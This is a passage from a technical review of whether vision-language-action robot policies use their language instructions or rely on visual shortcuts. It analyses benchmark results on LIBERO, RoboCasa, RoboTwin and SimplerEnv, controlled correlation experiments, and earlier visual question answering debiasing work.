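| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | no | 82.0% | 97.2% | 8.8% | 55.2% |

The Goal scores are about what guessing would produce. If Lian and colleagues' policy still completed its chosen task 97.4% of the time but chose one of the ten tasks regardless of the request, it would succeed in 9.7% of trials. Chen, Yang and colleagues found a similar drop, from 95.8% to 9.2%, with a policy that has only 49 million parameters and no vision-language model. Since three very different models fall to about the same level, the suite is almost certainly the cause.

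A policy that chooses tasks at random and one that always does the same task can both score near 10%. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that OpenVLA-OFT has a default task, such as turning on the stove, when it gets no usable instruction at test time.

Lian and colleagues attribute the high scores on the other suites to each scene there corresponding to a single task, but in Long, two of the ten tasks share a scene. A policy guessing between those two would fail half of the requests for them, or a tenth of all requests. That would lower the score from 92.0% to about 83%, so the shared scene is enough to account for the drop to 86.0%.

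In Spatial, by contrast, each layout has its own task, so the image is in principle enough to identify the task. Yet Lian and colleagues' policy lost 7.6 points there, about five standard errors, when trained without instructions. The layouts differ mainly in where the target bowl starts, so the policy has to tell similar images apart. An instruction that gives the bowl's position probably makes this easier to learn, even though the image already contains that information.

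### Small differences on RoboCasa

On RoboCasa's 24 household tasks, Lian and colleagues' policy succeeded in 44.7% of trials without instructions and 47.8% with them. Each version had 1,200 trials, so the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, and the gap could be due to chance. The image-only version scored higher than two policies (39.0% and 43.9%) that received instructions and used the same vision-language model but produced actions by other methods. On this benchmark, how a policy produces actions can matter more than whether it receives an instruction.

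The results for individual tasks are less uniform. The image-only version did better on ten tasks, worse on 13 and equally well on one. It did much worse at moving an object from a cutting board to a tiered basket (20% versus 56%) and from a plate to a bowl (26% versus 60%), so the instruction may matter in a few scenes. But it also did much better at putting a bottle in a cabinet (70% versus 46%), and removing the instruction is unlikely to explain that gain. Two training runs of the same model may differ by that much on a single task, so repeated runs would be needed to identify the tasks for which language matters.

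RoboTwin 2.0, where the first image almost always identifies the task, gave a similar result. Chen, Yang and colleagues' policy succeeded in 78.5% of trials without language and 75.8% with it. In a version with randomised surroundings, the figures were 76.1% and 73.4%. They suggest that language may even be slightly harmful when the scene determines the task. With 5,000 trials per figure, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the trials, but they trained with a single random seed, so it may reflect variation between training runs.

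### Why a small gap does not show that a policy ignores words

A policy can succeed without an input if another input supplies the same information. For example, Chen, Zhang and colleagues' policy succeeded on LIBERO-Object in 99.6% of trials with all its inputs, 97.2% without the instruction, 96.0% without the main camera image and 96.4% without the wrist camera image. These small losses don't show that the full policy ignored each missing input, because a policy that ignored the instruction and both cameras would have to choose among the groceries from its joint readings alone.

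Normally trained policies differ in how much they need the instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction only at test time. OpenVLA-OFT still averaged 69.1% on LIBERO, but π0 fell to 18.5%.

A large gap can also have more than one explanation, because removing an input can damage a policy even when the remaining inputs contain the same information. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' policy fell to 18.2% on LIBERO-Object without joint readings, although they point out that the images largely show the arm's position. The policy still predicted the recorded actions accurately but failed when it had to control the robot.

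Removing language can cause similar damage to a pretrained model. *GIFT* (2026) describes a policy that receives an instruction and a goal image, a picture of the desired result. Without the instructions, fine-tuning became unstable and success on the Grasp and Stack tasks fell to 0%. The goal image still specified the task, so ambiguity is an unlikely cause. A low image-only score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because it may mean that the task is ambiguous or only that the model trained badly.

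### Training loss on real recordings

Lian and colleagues' third experiment used BridgeData V2 and RT-1's training data. The model trained on images alone reached an action loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the model that also received instructions. They call these losses comparable and conclude that a model can find visual shortcuts even in diverse real-world data.

The loss without instructions (0.13) is about 60% higher than the loss with them (0.08). If the image fully determined the instruction, the two losses could be equal. The gap suggests that the instructions in these datasets carried information about the actions, though some of the gap may arise because language made the actions easier to learn, as it probably did on LIBERO-Spatial.

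The ratio may also understate the effect, because part of the 0.08 could be error that no model can remove. Lian and colleagues' action expert learns to turn random noise into a motion, and its loss is the squared error in the direction of that change. Chen, Zhang and colleagues derive the lowest value this kind of loss can reach, which is above zero whenever the same policy inputs can lead to different actions.

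The loss is also an average over whole recordings. If the instruction mattered only in the first fifth of each one, before the robot's movement revealed the task, the average difference of 0.05 would mean a difference of 0.25 in those frames. These are also training losses, and a model with billions of parameters can partly memorise which action goes with which image. This would lower the image-only loss even in scenes that allow many tasks, so loss on held-out recordings would be a better measure.

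### Failure in SimplerEnv

Lian and colleagues then tested the image-only policy in SimplerEnv, where it succeeded in almost no trials, compared with 55.2% for the version with instructions. They regard this as their key evidence for a visual shortcut, because the policy fitted its training data reasonably well but failed in a new setting.

The test was hard for this policy because it did not know the task and had to work from simulated images after training on real ones. Not knowing the task is unlikely to explain a score near zero on its own. If a policy had to choose among five plausible tasks and performed its choice as well as the full policy does, it would still succeed in about 11% of trials. A score of 1% would require about 50 equally likely tasks. The image-only policy may have depended on details such as lighting or background, as Lian and colleagues suggest, and failed when the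 simulator rendered them differently.

Even if that is right, it describes a policy that never received an instruction. The normal version faced the same simulated images and succeeded in more than half of its trials. If normal training on these datasets had produced a policy that ignored language, that policy should have failed as badly as the image-only version. The result is therefore better evidence that the normal policy benefits from its instructions than that it ignores them. It may use them to choose the task, or training with language may have given it visual features that carry over better to simulation.

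Testing both versions on a real robot in one of the BridgeData V2 kitchens would avoid the shift from real to simulated images. Researchers could also record whether the image-only policy completes any sensible task, not just the requested one. This would distinguish a policy that puts the carrot in the sink instead of on the requested plate from one that cannot pick up the carrot.

### An image-only policy on a real robot

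The closest real-robot experiment comes from research on exploration. In *Behavioral Exploration*, Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025) trained a behavioural-cloning policy on BridgeData V2 without any text and ran it on a WidowX, the arm used to record that dataset. They placed two objects in front of the robot and gave it five attempts to touch each object at least once. They ran eight trials on each of three such set-ups.

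The paper's method, which accounts for what the robot has already tried, succeeded roughly 40% more often than the cloning policy and needed two fewer attempts on average. The cloning policy therefore succeeded in at most about 70% of trials. A policy that reached for one of the two objects at random each time would touch both in 94% of trials, so the cloning policy must either have tended to repeat its choice of object or have often missed. A firm preference for one object would resemble OpenVLA-OFT's default task on LIBERO-Goal, but it would not show that BridgeData V2 has only one task per scene, because the experimenters set up this scene themselves.

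Wagenmaker and colleagues also tested policies on LIBERO-90, another LIBERO collection with 90 tasks in 21 scenes, without telling the policies which task to perform. Each policy could make up to 15 attempts. Their method needed between a third and half as many attempts as ordinary behavioural cloning to find the hidden task. Ordinary cloning has no memory of earlier attempts, so it tends to repeat the behaviours most common in its training data.

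### Goal images instead of words

Earlier comparisons replaced the instruction with a goal image, which still specified the task. Walke and colleagues trained several policies on BridgeData V2 and tested them on a real robot, with ten trials per task. Two of the policies were simple behavioural-cloning models with the same type of image encoder, one conditioned on goal images and the other on sentences.

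| Policy | How it receives the task | Familiar tasks | New objects or environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | goal image | 49% | 60% |
| Behavioural cloning | sentence | 23% | 8% |
| RT-1 | sentence | 49% | 50% |

The simple language policy did much worse than its goal-image counterpart. It failed all ten attempts to put corn in a pot, while the goal-image policy succeeded in nine. If the scene alone had been enough to identify and perform this task, the language policy could have ignored its sentence and done better. But a goal image also shows where the corn should end up, so it helps the policy both choose the task and perform the movement. RT-1, which takes sentences, matched the goal-image policy on familiar tasks, though it also had larger images and a memory of recent frames.

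*Octo* (2024) allows a closer comparison because the same policy accepts either a goal image or a language instruction. Its success rate on WidowX tasks was 25% higher with goal images. In Nair and colleagues' six simulated tasks, however, LOReL with language instructions outperformed methods that compared the current image with a goal image.

A policy that receives both a goal image and an instruction can neglect the image. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) tests a fine-tuned version of Octo with goal images from nine generators. With only the goal image, success rates differed by 20 points between the best and worst generators. Adding a correct instruction reduced the difference to 4 points, and the paper concludes that the policy largely ignored the goal image. A policy therefore does not always favour images over words when the two are redundant, although the goal image here was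 an extra input, not the robot's view of the scene.

### What a dataset paper should report

Papers that introduce a dataset or benchmark should report the image-only score beside the score with instructions, separately for each group of scenes, because an average can hide where language matters. Lian and colleagues' policy averaged 96.5% with instructions and 71.4% without across LIBERO's four suites, but nearly all of that difference came from the Goal suite.

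Reporting the score expected from a policy that knows only the scene would also help. If every task has equally many trials and the opening image shows nothing more than the scene, such a policy can match one task per scene, or 75% of the tasks in the four LIBERO suites. Multiplying that by the full score of 96.5% gives 72.4%, close to the measured 71.4%. For LIBERO-90, the limit is 21 of 90 tasks, or 23%. A measured score well above the expected value would suggest that the policy can identify the task from details in the images that the scene count missed, such as a drawer that is already open. If the score is well below the expected value, that would suggest that removing the instruction harmed training.

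Some evaluations already include related safeguards. The real-robot tests in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) use only scenes with more than one possible task. *MESA* (2026) reports that π0.5, when given a random instruction from the benchmark, succeeds only when it happens to attempt the right task. That check requires no retraining, but it measures how one trained policy responds to wrong instructions, not how much a policy could learn from the images alone.

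For large real-world datasets, where robot trials are expensive, developers could start by comparing the losses of policies trained with and without instructions on held-out recordings. They should report losses on the opening frames separately, because the robot's movements do not yet show which task it is doing. They should also hold out whole scenes as well as individual recordings, because a policy that has memorised which task belongs to a familiar kitchen may have no such cue in a new one.

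## Experiments that strengthen or break the link between scene and task

LIBERO's suites allow a rough comparison of policies trained with and without a scene–task correlation. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* starts a policy in a familiar scene but gives it the instruction for another task that is possible there. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, OpenVLA-OFT completes the instructed task in 97% of trials. On LIBERO-Object, where each scene has its own task, it does so in at most 1% of trials and completes the scene's usual task in at least 97%. The suites also differ in their objects and motions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the correlation. Several teams have therefore altered the correlation and retrained the policies.

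### Tying the camera viewpoint to the task

Xing and colleagues built training sets from LIBERO-Spatial, whose tasks differ in where the target bowl starts. They split the starting positions into two sets and showed set A only from one range of camera angles and set B only from another. For the test, they swapped the ranges, so a policy that had learned to infer the task from the camera angle would reach for a position from the wrong set.

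Xing and colleagues trained three policies this way: Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction; MiniVLA, a VLA with under a billion parameters; and π0, which its developers had already trained on large robot datasets. For each task, they rendered LIBERO's 50 recordings from four random viewpoints each, producing 200 demonstrations. They varied the number of bowl positions in each set from one to five. They also varied the width of each range of angles, the distance between the two ranges, and whether the two sets of positions were interleaved or in separate areas.

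When the sets were narrow and far apart, all three policies failed every swapped trial. Success rose above zero as variety within each set grew or the gap between the sets shrank, except that extra bowl positions did not help Diffusion Policy. Human raters also gave each trial a shortcut score of 1 for a clear attempt at the wrong task, 0.5 for ambiguous behaviour and 0 otherwise. This score fell before success began to rise, so the policies stopped relying on the viewpoint before they could complete the right task.

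Xing and colleagues searched for the range of settings in which each policy's behaviour changed, so their results show that the correlation matters, but not how much variety a laboratory would need. Increasing variety in this design also reduces the distance between the two ranges. If their centres are 60 degrees apart, widening each range from 5 to 20 degrees on either side of its centre shrinks the gap between them from 50 degrees to 20.

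The simulated test also depends less on language than it may seem, because Xing and colleagues removed the second bowl that LIBERO-Spatial normally includes. A policy could therefore succeed by finding the only bowl, without using the instruction. The policies that failed responded to neither the instruction nor the visible bowl.

Adding viewpoints reduced success when each one identified a task. MiniVLA learned ten tasks from either two viewpoints, with five tasks each, or ten viewpoints, with one task each. With ten viewpoints, success on swapped pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero, although the test positions and viewpoints were the same in both cases.

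A separate team, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), found the same failure with another VLA in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. Ordinary training produced no successes on swapped pairings and a shortcut score of 0.73. An unfamiliar camera angle could by itself explain the lack of successes, but not why the arm went so consistently to the position paired with that angle in training.

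### Breaking the link on a real arm

Xing and colleagues' real-robot experiment is a better test of language, because both possible targets were on the table. The left camera recorded only "place tissue bag into the plate" and the right camera only "place snack bag into the plate", with 20 demonstrations of each. The team fine-tuned π0 on these recordings, then tested each instruction with the other camera. They also tried two additions to the training data.

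| Training data | Success on swapped pairings | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 20% | 0.6 |
| With a third object, recorded from both viewpoints | 75% | 0 |
| With synthetic images from the other viewpoint | 55% | 0.15 |

Xing and colleagues ran ten trials per condition. A rate of 75% is impossible with ten trials, so each figure presumably combines both swapped pairings. That gives 4 successes out of 20 with the original data, 15 with the third object added and 11 with synthetic images added. Adding the third object improved on the original data by about four standard errors, and adding synthetic images did so by about two and a half. The difference between the two additions could easily be due to chance.

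The success with the third object is more surprising because the training data still contained neither swapped pairing. Each camera now recorded two tasks, so the viewpoint alone no longer identified the task, and π0 apparently applied what it learned from the new object to the two bags. But the new recordings also gave π0 more training data. Training another copy of π0 with the same number of extra demonstrations of the original pairings would show how much of the gain came from the additional data alone.

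The synthetic images came from ZeroNVS, which redrew every image as if from the other camera, so both tasks now occurred with both viewpoints. Since both bags were in view, the policy then needed the instruction to choose between them. Flaws in the generated images may have caused the remaining failures.

Xing and colleagues also tried swapping objects within images. They recorded a banana task from the left with a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon task from the right without one. Each set again had 20 demonstrations, but only the target was on the table. A program then cut the target out of each image, filled in the background, pasted the other object in its place and put the original elsewhere as a distractor. In tests with both objects present, the swaps lowered π0's shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25.

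In SimplerEnv, the same approach lowered the score only from 1.0 to 0.68. The training set had 242 successful runs, 116 from the simulated RT-1 environment and 126 from the simulated Bridge environment. Xing and colleagues did not report success rates for either object-swapping test, partly because they used a simplified form of image editing, so the scores measure which object the arm went for, not whether it completed the task. The edited images were also the first training data in which π0 had to choose between two objects, which may explain some of the improvement.

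### The same demonstrations, different policies

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested whether a correlation in the demonstrations is enough to make every policy trained on them take the shortcut. They used two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each tied to its own viewpoint, and compared π0 and π0.5 with SmolVLA, a much smaller VLA, and with altered versions of SmolVLA.

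A repeat of the test in RoboTwin 2.0 used a different cue, background color. The robot had to put a cube on a blue mat to its left or a red mat to its right. In training, the background was brown for the left mat and white for the right mat. The table shows results with these pairings swapped, averaged over three training runs. The viewpoint results are for the largest difference in angle.

| Policy | Viewpoint: success | Viewpoint: shortcut | Background: success | Background: shortcut |
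|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, action expert not pretrained | 4% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA, older vision-language model | 4% | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

SmolVLA never took the shortcut in either test, while π0 and π0.5 almost always did. The vision-language model accounts for part of this difference. The most shortcut-prone of the SmolVLA versions Gerigk and colleagues tested used PaliGemma, the vision-language model in π0. A version built on Qwen2.5-VL also took the shortcut often, although Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark scores of the vision-language models they tried. Pretraining on robot actions matters too, since SmolVLA without it always followed the background.

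When Gerigk and colleagues swapped the viewpoint pairings used in training, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 62% to 10%. When they swapped the backgrounds, it fell from 98% to 5%. SmolVLA avoided the wrong target but still failed, so the correlation had impaired its movements even though it had not determined its choice of task.

Chance during training also affects the results. SmolVLA without action pretraining took the shortcut 17% of the time on average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The figures would be about the same if two runs never took the shortcut and one took it half the time. A single training run may therefore be misleading.

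On a real two-armed robot, a stronger cue also made the shortcut more common. Gerigk and colleagues paired a purple cup with the left target and a green cup with the right, and SmolVLA never took the shortcut. When they added a blue towel to the background of the purple-cup recordings, SmolVLA took the shortcut in 11 of 40 swapped trials (27.5%). The rate for the version with the older vision-language model rose from 17.5% to 100%.

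Gerigk and colleagues also looked for a way to predict shortcuts without running the robot. They average a policy's internal activity, just before it produces an action, over the first frames of each trained pairing, which gives two reference points. In a swapped pairing, one reference point has the same instruction and the other has the same visual cue. Their "action margin" is

m = (distance to the same-instruction point − distance to the same-cue point) / distance between the two points.

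The margin runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the activity is closer to the pairing with the same cue. Across 21 combinations of seven policies and three viewpoint differences, the margin correlated strongly with the shortcut rate (Kendall's tau = 0.83). In roughly nine out of ten pairs of combinations, the one with the higher margin also had the higher shortcut rate. The combinations are not fully independent, because each policy appears three times. Researchers must know the cue in advance to use this measure, so it cannot reveal a correlation they do not already suspect.

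*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* provides the strongest evidence that the dataset alone does not determine whether a policy follows instructions. It added a coloured square to a corner of every main-camera training image in LIBERO-Goal, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks, so the image always identified the task. In tests that paired one task's square with another task's instruction, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy performed the task that matched the square in only 7–8% of trials.

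In this training set the instruction added no information about the action, yet the policy depended on it almost completely. This contradicts the claim that a policy cannot learn to use language when the image determines the task. The proposed explanation is that the pretrained model could already use words, so the policy fitted the demonstrations that way before it learned what the colours meant. The square's size may also matter, because it covers only a corner of one image, while a new viewpoint or background changes most of the picture. Tinting the whole image a different colour for each task would help to separate these explanations.

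### Training in scenes that require the instruction

Researchers can also do the opposite, recording many tasks in each scene and checking what a policy learns from the instructions. *RoboFollow* does this with nine policies, each fine-tuned on the benchmark's 3,750 simulated demonstrations. Its main measure, the intent score, gives credit for going to the right object or place at each stage, even if the robot then drops something. The benchmark groups its tasks into four kinds of scene and tests each in four ways.

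In Scene 1, for example, a training instruction might be to pick up the block to the right of the red ball. One test swaps the red ball with a green one, so the same words refer to a different block. Another leaves everything in place but uses the instruction to pick up "the block to the left of the red cylinder", which combines familiar words in a new way to describe a familiar target. The last changes both the layout and the words. The training data contains all the movements these tests require. The table shows π0.5's intent scores.

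| Test | Scene 1: spatial relations | Scene 2: colour, size and shape | Scene 3: route and orientation | Scene 4: order, negation and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 99.1% | 100.0% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| Layout changed | 45.5% | 77.5% | 66.9% | 34.0% |
| Words recombined | 58.0% | 32.4% | 30.0% | 33.6% |
| Both changed | 44.9% | 34.2% | 42.5% | 22.9% |

π0.5 clearly uses the instruction. With an empty one, its average over all 16 cells falls from 55.7% to 12.3%, and its average under training conditions falls from 92% to 15%. But the lower rows suggest that it often treats a familiar sentence as a label for a particular movement, without working out which object the words describe.

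π0 is a clearer case. Its intent score in Scene 1 falls from 98.2% under training conditions to zero when the layout changes. A policy that picked a block at random would sometimes be right, so a score of zero suggests that π0 kept going to the old place. Five other policies also scored zero on this test, although one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, had hardly learned the training tasks.

The training data allow this behaviour. Recording many tasks in a scene prevents a policy from inferring the task from the image, but *RoboFollow* moves the objects by only 1–2 cm between demonstrations with the same layout, so "the block to the right of the red ball" is always in nearly the same place. The relevant quantity is I(a; v | ℓ), the information the image adds about the action once the instruction is known. The image still helps the robot guide its gripper, but it adds little about which part of the table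 to reach for. To make a policy depend on both the image and the instruction, a dataset would have to vary the layouts as well as the tasks.

*RoboFollow* did not test more varied layouts in training, but it did test three other changes with π0.5 in Scene 2:

- Doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task raised the score for changed layouts from 69.8% to 75.7%, and for recombined words from 33.5% to 37.8%.
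- Using five wordings per task instead of one raised the score for changed layouts from 72.8% to 79.0%, but left the score for recombined words almost unchanged, at about 32%.
- Training for 6,000 steps instead of 2,000 raised the score under training conditions from 86.4% to 93.6%, but lowered it for changed layouts from 79.2% to 75.7%.

Longer training may have made the policy rely more on remembered positions, which would explain the last result, but the drop is small enough to be due to chance.

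In a small real-robot test, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with eight training instructions and 6 of 40 with eight new ones. These totals are hard to interpret because a tendency to pick up the blue cube could explain all six successes with new instructions. Four were for "pick up the blue cube" and two were for "pick up the larger blue object", which is the same cube if the objects match those in the simulated scene. In one trial, the policy also tried to pick up the blue cube when the instruction asked for the red one. The new instructions were also not matched in difficulty to the training instructions.

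### Instructions that retrieve a remembered movement

A policy that uses its instruction can therefore still fail to look for the object the instruction names. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated these possibilities by recording where the gripper first closed in five LIBERO-Object tasks. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction. In the other, they kept the scene but requested a different object, which was in a different place than in its own training demonstrations. The table shows where the gripper first closed for six VLAs.

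| Policy | Objects swapped: old place | Objects swapped: requested object | New request: scene's usual target | New request: requested object's old place | New request: requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 0% | 84% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 99.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
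| π0.5 | 60.5% | 21% | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

When the objects are swapped, the first five policies all return to the old place, so this test barely distinguishes them. Given the new request, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and usually SmolVLA go to the scene's usual target regardless of the words, the visual shortcut that scene–task correlations would predict. The π policies respond to the words, but mostly by going where the requested object was in training, which Zhang and colleagues call an "instruction shortcut".

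Following the scene and following the instruction fit the training data equally well, because either one is enough to predict where the target will be in LIBERO-Object. A model that resists one correlation may still rely on another. SmolVLA avoided the viewpoint shortcut in Gerigk and colleagues' experiment but usually followed the scene in this one.

π0.5's results help to explain a puzzling figure from *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. When that experiment changed the instruction in LIBERO-Object scenes, π0.5 completed the new task in 28% of trials, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. Some of the 28% may be cases where the requested object happened to be in its old place, and some of the 42% may be cases where the arm went to that place and found something else. A tester who counted only successes would not notice this habit.

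Zhang and colleagues then examined the inside of π0.5 to find out whether it could locate the moved object at all. The instruction can reach the part of the network that generates actions either directly or through the representations of image patches, which also take in the words. They blocked each route in turn during 200 trials with swapped objects. They used a stricter count here, excluding two tasks in which the moved object stood in another task's usual place.

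With both routes open, π0.5 reached the moved object 29 times. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. π0.5 could therefore locate the object to some extent, but the direct route often sent the arm to the remembered place instead. In the original scenes, the policy reached its target in 199 of 200 trials even with the direct route blocked. Ordinary tests cannot reveal this conflict because the object is still in its remembered place.

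Neither change helped π0 reach the moved object. In π0.5, attention from the object's name to the moved object is about 6.4 times the image average, while in π0 it is close to the average. The models already differed in this way before their developers fine-tuned them on the same LIBERO demonstrations. As in Gerigk and colleagues' comparison, earlier training affected what the policies learned from identical data.

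A policy can adjust a remembered movement when an object is moved a short distance. Zhang and colleagues moved three LIBERO-Goal objects to empty places and found that π0.5 reached them in all cases when the move was less than 20 cm, in 55% of cases when it was 20–30 cm, and in 24% when it was further. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) similarly reports that π0.5 followed a target by sight when it was moved 10 cm. When two objects were swapped and also shifted, the policy tracked the wrong one in all nine trials, because that object was nearest to the familiar place. Across 381 trials with various changes, 69% followed a familiar behaviour and 27% at least roughly met the new requirement.

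A model can learn the same kind of association for a single word. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes training data for a coffee-making task in which "red" was always paired with a downward movement. When the red object was at the top, the word still triggered the downward movement.

These results suggest that the usual test for visual shortcuts, in which a researcher changes the instruction and checks whether the robot's behavior changes, is too weak. π0 would pass it, although in Zhang and colleagues' tests it never reached the object named in the new instruction. A stricter test would change the instruction and the layout separately, and record where the arm goes as well as whether the robot completes the task.

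### From two tasks to large mixed datasets

Xing and colleagues also tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment itself. In SimplerEnv, they asked each policy to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge data. All three consistently picked up a cola can instead, a task found only in the RT-1 data. This resembles the failures in the small experiments, but a single instruction cannot establish how common the problem is. The test also doesn't show whether the cue was the background, the robot, the camera or a combination of these, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the specific correlations such policies exploit.

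The controlled experiments mostly use perfect correlations, in which a cue and a task always occur together, but in a large collection a kitchen may have one common task and several rare ones. The third-object experiment suggests that a modest amount of shared data can help, but no experiment here gradually increases the share of swapped pairings from zero. It is therefore unclear whether a policy trained on a scene with a 95/5 split between two tasks would behave more like one trained on a single task or one trained on an even split.

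A shortcut could be more or less likely with only two tasks than in a large dataset. A policy needs to learn only one visual distinction to separate two tasks, while separating hundreds may be easier using words that recur across scenes, such as "carrot" or "open". But a large dataset also contains many more accidental cues. Gerigk and colleagues limit their conclusions to pairs of tasks, and *RoboFollow*'s simple objects and short tasks leave out much of the variety of real kitchens.

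Most of the experiments also involve fine-tuning an existing model on a small dataset, so they are most relevant to a laboratory that adapts a general policy with a few dozen demonstrations, as Xing and colleagues did with π0. π0's earlier training on large datasets did not prevent the shortcut, but this result does not show that the earlier training caused it.

A closer test for large datasets would start with a collection that has several tasks in many of its scenes. Researchers could draw two samples with the same scenes, tasks and number of demonstrations, but keep one task per scene in one sample and several in the other. They could train the same model several times on each sample, then test it in the training scenes on tasks that neither sample had included there. Moving the target in half of those trials would also show whether a policy that uses the instruction locates the object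 or repeats a memorized movement.

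## The earlier case of visual question answering

Researchers on visual question answering (VQA) ran a comparison much like this one ten years ago, training the same models on equal amounts of more and less balanced data. A VQA model answers a question about an image, such as "What color is the banana?" *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the free-form version of the task with a dataset of about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. Models trained on it could often answer without using the image. For example, they could answer "yellow" to the banana question because most bananas are yellow. Robot datasets have the opposite redundancy, because the image makes the instruction unnecessary. The same information-theoretic limits apply to both problems, and VQA researchers have had longer to find out which remedies work.

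### How often the question was enough

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot et al., 2016) reports that in the first VQA dataset, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy. This was partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the images, so they asked about a clock tower, for example, only when the image contained one.

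The answer was "yes" for 98% of the questions starting "Is there a clock". That leaves 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the answer, which is the most information the image can add.

Goyal and colleagues also trained a network on the questions alone. It scored 48.2%, compared with 60.4% for the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge and 27.4% for always answering "yes". The 12-point gap is evidence that the winner used the image.

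### Two similar images with different answers

To make the image matter more, Goyal and colleagues looked for a second image for each question. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 24 images similar to the original and picked one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both, so it must get at least one wrong. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as the original dataset.

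The table shows accuracy for the question-only network and two models that also receive the image. The third column of figures gives results for training on a balanced set cut to about the size of the original one.

| Model | Original training, original test | Original training, balanced test | Balanced training of equal size, balanced test | Full balanced training, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
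| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 41.5% | 43.0% |
| Hierarchical Co-attention | 57.1% | 50.3% | 51.9% | 54.6% |
| MCB, the 2016 winner | 60.4% | 54.2% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

Every model scored six or seven points lower on the balanced test. Training on a balanced set of the same size recovered just under two points for the models with images and almost nothing for the question-only network, so balancing did help the models use the image. Doubling the balanced training set added about three more points, but the question-only network also gained 1.5 points, so better use of the image explains only part of that improvement.

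Goyal and colleagues also counted how often a model answered correctly for both images in a pair. Hierarchical Co-attention did so for 13.5% of pairs when trained on the original data and 17.7% when trained on the balanced data. The share of pairs in which it gave both images the same answer was 59.9% with the original data and 49.4% with the balanced data. The equivalent robot test would give a policy two instructions in the same scene and count a success only if it completed both tasks.

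The balancing was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable second image, often because the usual answer is nearly always true, as with yellow bananas. For about 9%, the new answer matched the old one. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reports that a question-only network still scored 68% on yes/no questions in VQA v2, where perfect balance would have limited it to 50%.

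### Different answers in training and testing

The remaining biases in VQA v2 were the same in the training and test data, so models still benefited from memorising them. Agrawal and colleagues removed this benefit without collecting new data. They grouped the questions by their first few words and their answer, then assigned each whole group to either training or testing. For example, questions that begin "What color is the" might have the answer "white" in training and "black" in the test. Still, 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in the training questions. The resulting dataset is called VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

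Accuracy fell sharply between VQA v2 and its re-split version, VQA-CP v2. The question-only network dropped from 43.0% to 16.0%, the widely used Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) from 52.0% to 25.0%, and MCB from 59.7% to 36.3%.

VQA-CP penalises any use of training frequencies, including uses that would help with ordinary photographs, so these drops do not measure how often the models ignored the image. A model may use the image and still be unable to tell whether a badly lit plate is white or grey. It would then sensibly choose the colour that was more common in training, but VQA-CP makes that choice wrong.

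### Penalties for answering from the question alone

*Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee, 2018) changes the training method instead of the data. It attaches a small second network to the part of a VQA model that encodes the question. The second network learns to predict the answer from that encoding, while the main model learns to alter the encoding so that the second network fails.

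Too strong a penalty also removes information the model needs, such as that "What color" calls for a colour. *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (Grand and Belinkov, 2019) gives an example of this, in which a model answers "beach" to a question that calls for an animal.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues added a second term that rewards the main model for being more certain than the question-only network:

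H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image).

If both networks' predictions matched the true probabilities, this would be the conditional mutual information I(answer; image | question). Its counterpart for robots is I(a; ℓ | v), which measures how much information an instruction adds about the action, given what the robot sees. In practice the match is loose, because nothing forces the two networks' predictions to be consistent with each other.

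In *RUBi*, Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019) change how much the model learns from each example. During training, a question-only network gives each possible answer a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the main model's score for that answer. For a question about a banana's colour, "yellow" gets a high weight. In their worked example, this lowers the loss on a picture of a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06, so the model learns little from it. For a green banana, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. They discard the question-only network after training.

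The table shows accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by answer type, then overall accuracy after retraining on VQA v2. UpDn is a stronger model than SAN.

| Model | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
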